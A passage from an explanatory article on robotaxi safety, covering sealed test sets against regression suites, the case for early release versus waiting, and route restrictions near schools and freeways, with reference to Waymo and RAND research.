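2. They run the regression suite on every version, but don't train on it. Any failure blocks the release until somebody explains it.
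3. An independent team holds a sealed set of new scenes and runs it once, on the version that the developer intends to release.
4. After that run, the sealed scenes move into the regression suite, and the independent team writes new ones.

The report should give the scores for the regression suite and the sealed set side by side. If a version passes 100% of the regression suite and 93% of equally difficult sealed scenes, the seven-point gap is a rough measure of how far the developer has tuned the software to the regression suite. If writing new scenes for every release is too expensive, the company can save the sealed set for major releases and repairs to serious faults, and use automatically generated variations for the rest.

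### Releasing early or waiting

People who favour early release point out that delay also leads to deaths. By Waymo's figures, its cars have 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers. At two million miles a week, keeping them off the road for a year would mean about 320 more injury crashes. With the lower IIHS benchmark for San Francisco, the estimate would be about 100. Both estimates assume that every robotaxi mile replaces one that a person would have driven in the same area.

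The argument also applies to cars only slightly safer than people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND modelled a wide range of futures. In most of them, allowing automated cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver saved more lives than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Developers also learn from having cars on the road, and some hazards will appear only there.

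That model applies only if the cars are known to be safer, which developers can't yet show for a new system. Its case for early release also weakens if the public rejects the technology after a few shocking crashes. A good record in one domain is a poor guide to safety in another. Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so its many millions of miles on city streets provide little evidence of how its cars handle lane closures at 65 mph.

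Average crash rates also don't show who bears the risk. A passenger chooses to ride in a robotaxi, but a child getting off a school bus hasn't chosen to be exposed to one. Fewer crashes at junctions don't make that child safer. Koopman also objects to treating an incident as harmless because nobody was hurt, since a growing fleet will eventually have a similar incident that injures someone. He wants companies to fix a hazard the first time they see it, without waiting for a news story, and notes that aviation did not become safe by waiting for crashes.

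Koopman thinks developers could easily take a decade to catch enough edge cases for the remaining risk to be acceptable, if they ever do. There is good reason to doubt that this rules out robotaxis today, because Waymo's cars already have a better crash record than human drivers on average. But that record is not a reason to keep cars with a known fault on the road while engineers work on a fix.

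A developer can often keep most of the benefit of running its cars by avoiding only the conditions that cause trouble. After the May incidents, Waymo kept its cars off freeways until it had a repair. Its filing describes no similar restriction for school buses between the first known incident and the update, although the Austin school district wanted the cars to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Avoiding a few streets for two hours on school days would have reduced service very little, so the case for a restriction was stronger near schools than on freeways.

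A restriction can create its own safety risks. A trip that avoids the freeway takes longer and passes more pedestrians and junctions. Before California reopens its freeways to Waymo, the DMV could ask the company for the crash rate on the replacement routes and the number of closures its test cars have met, with a specialist on board, since the last repair. If those cars have met 40 different closures without an error, the failure rate could still be as high as 7%.
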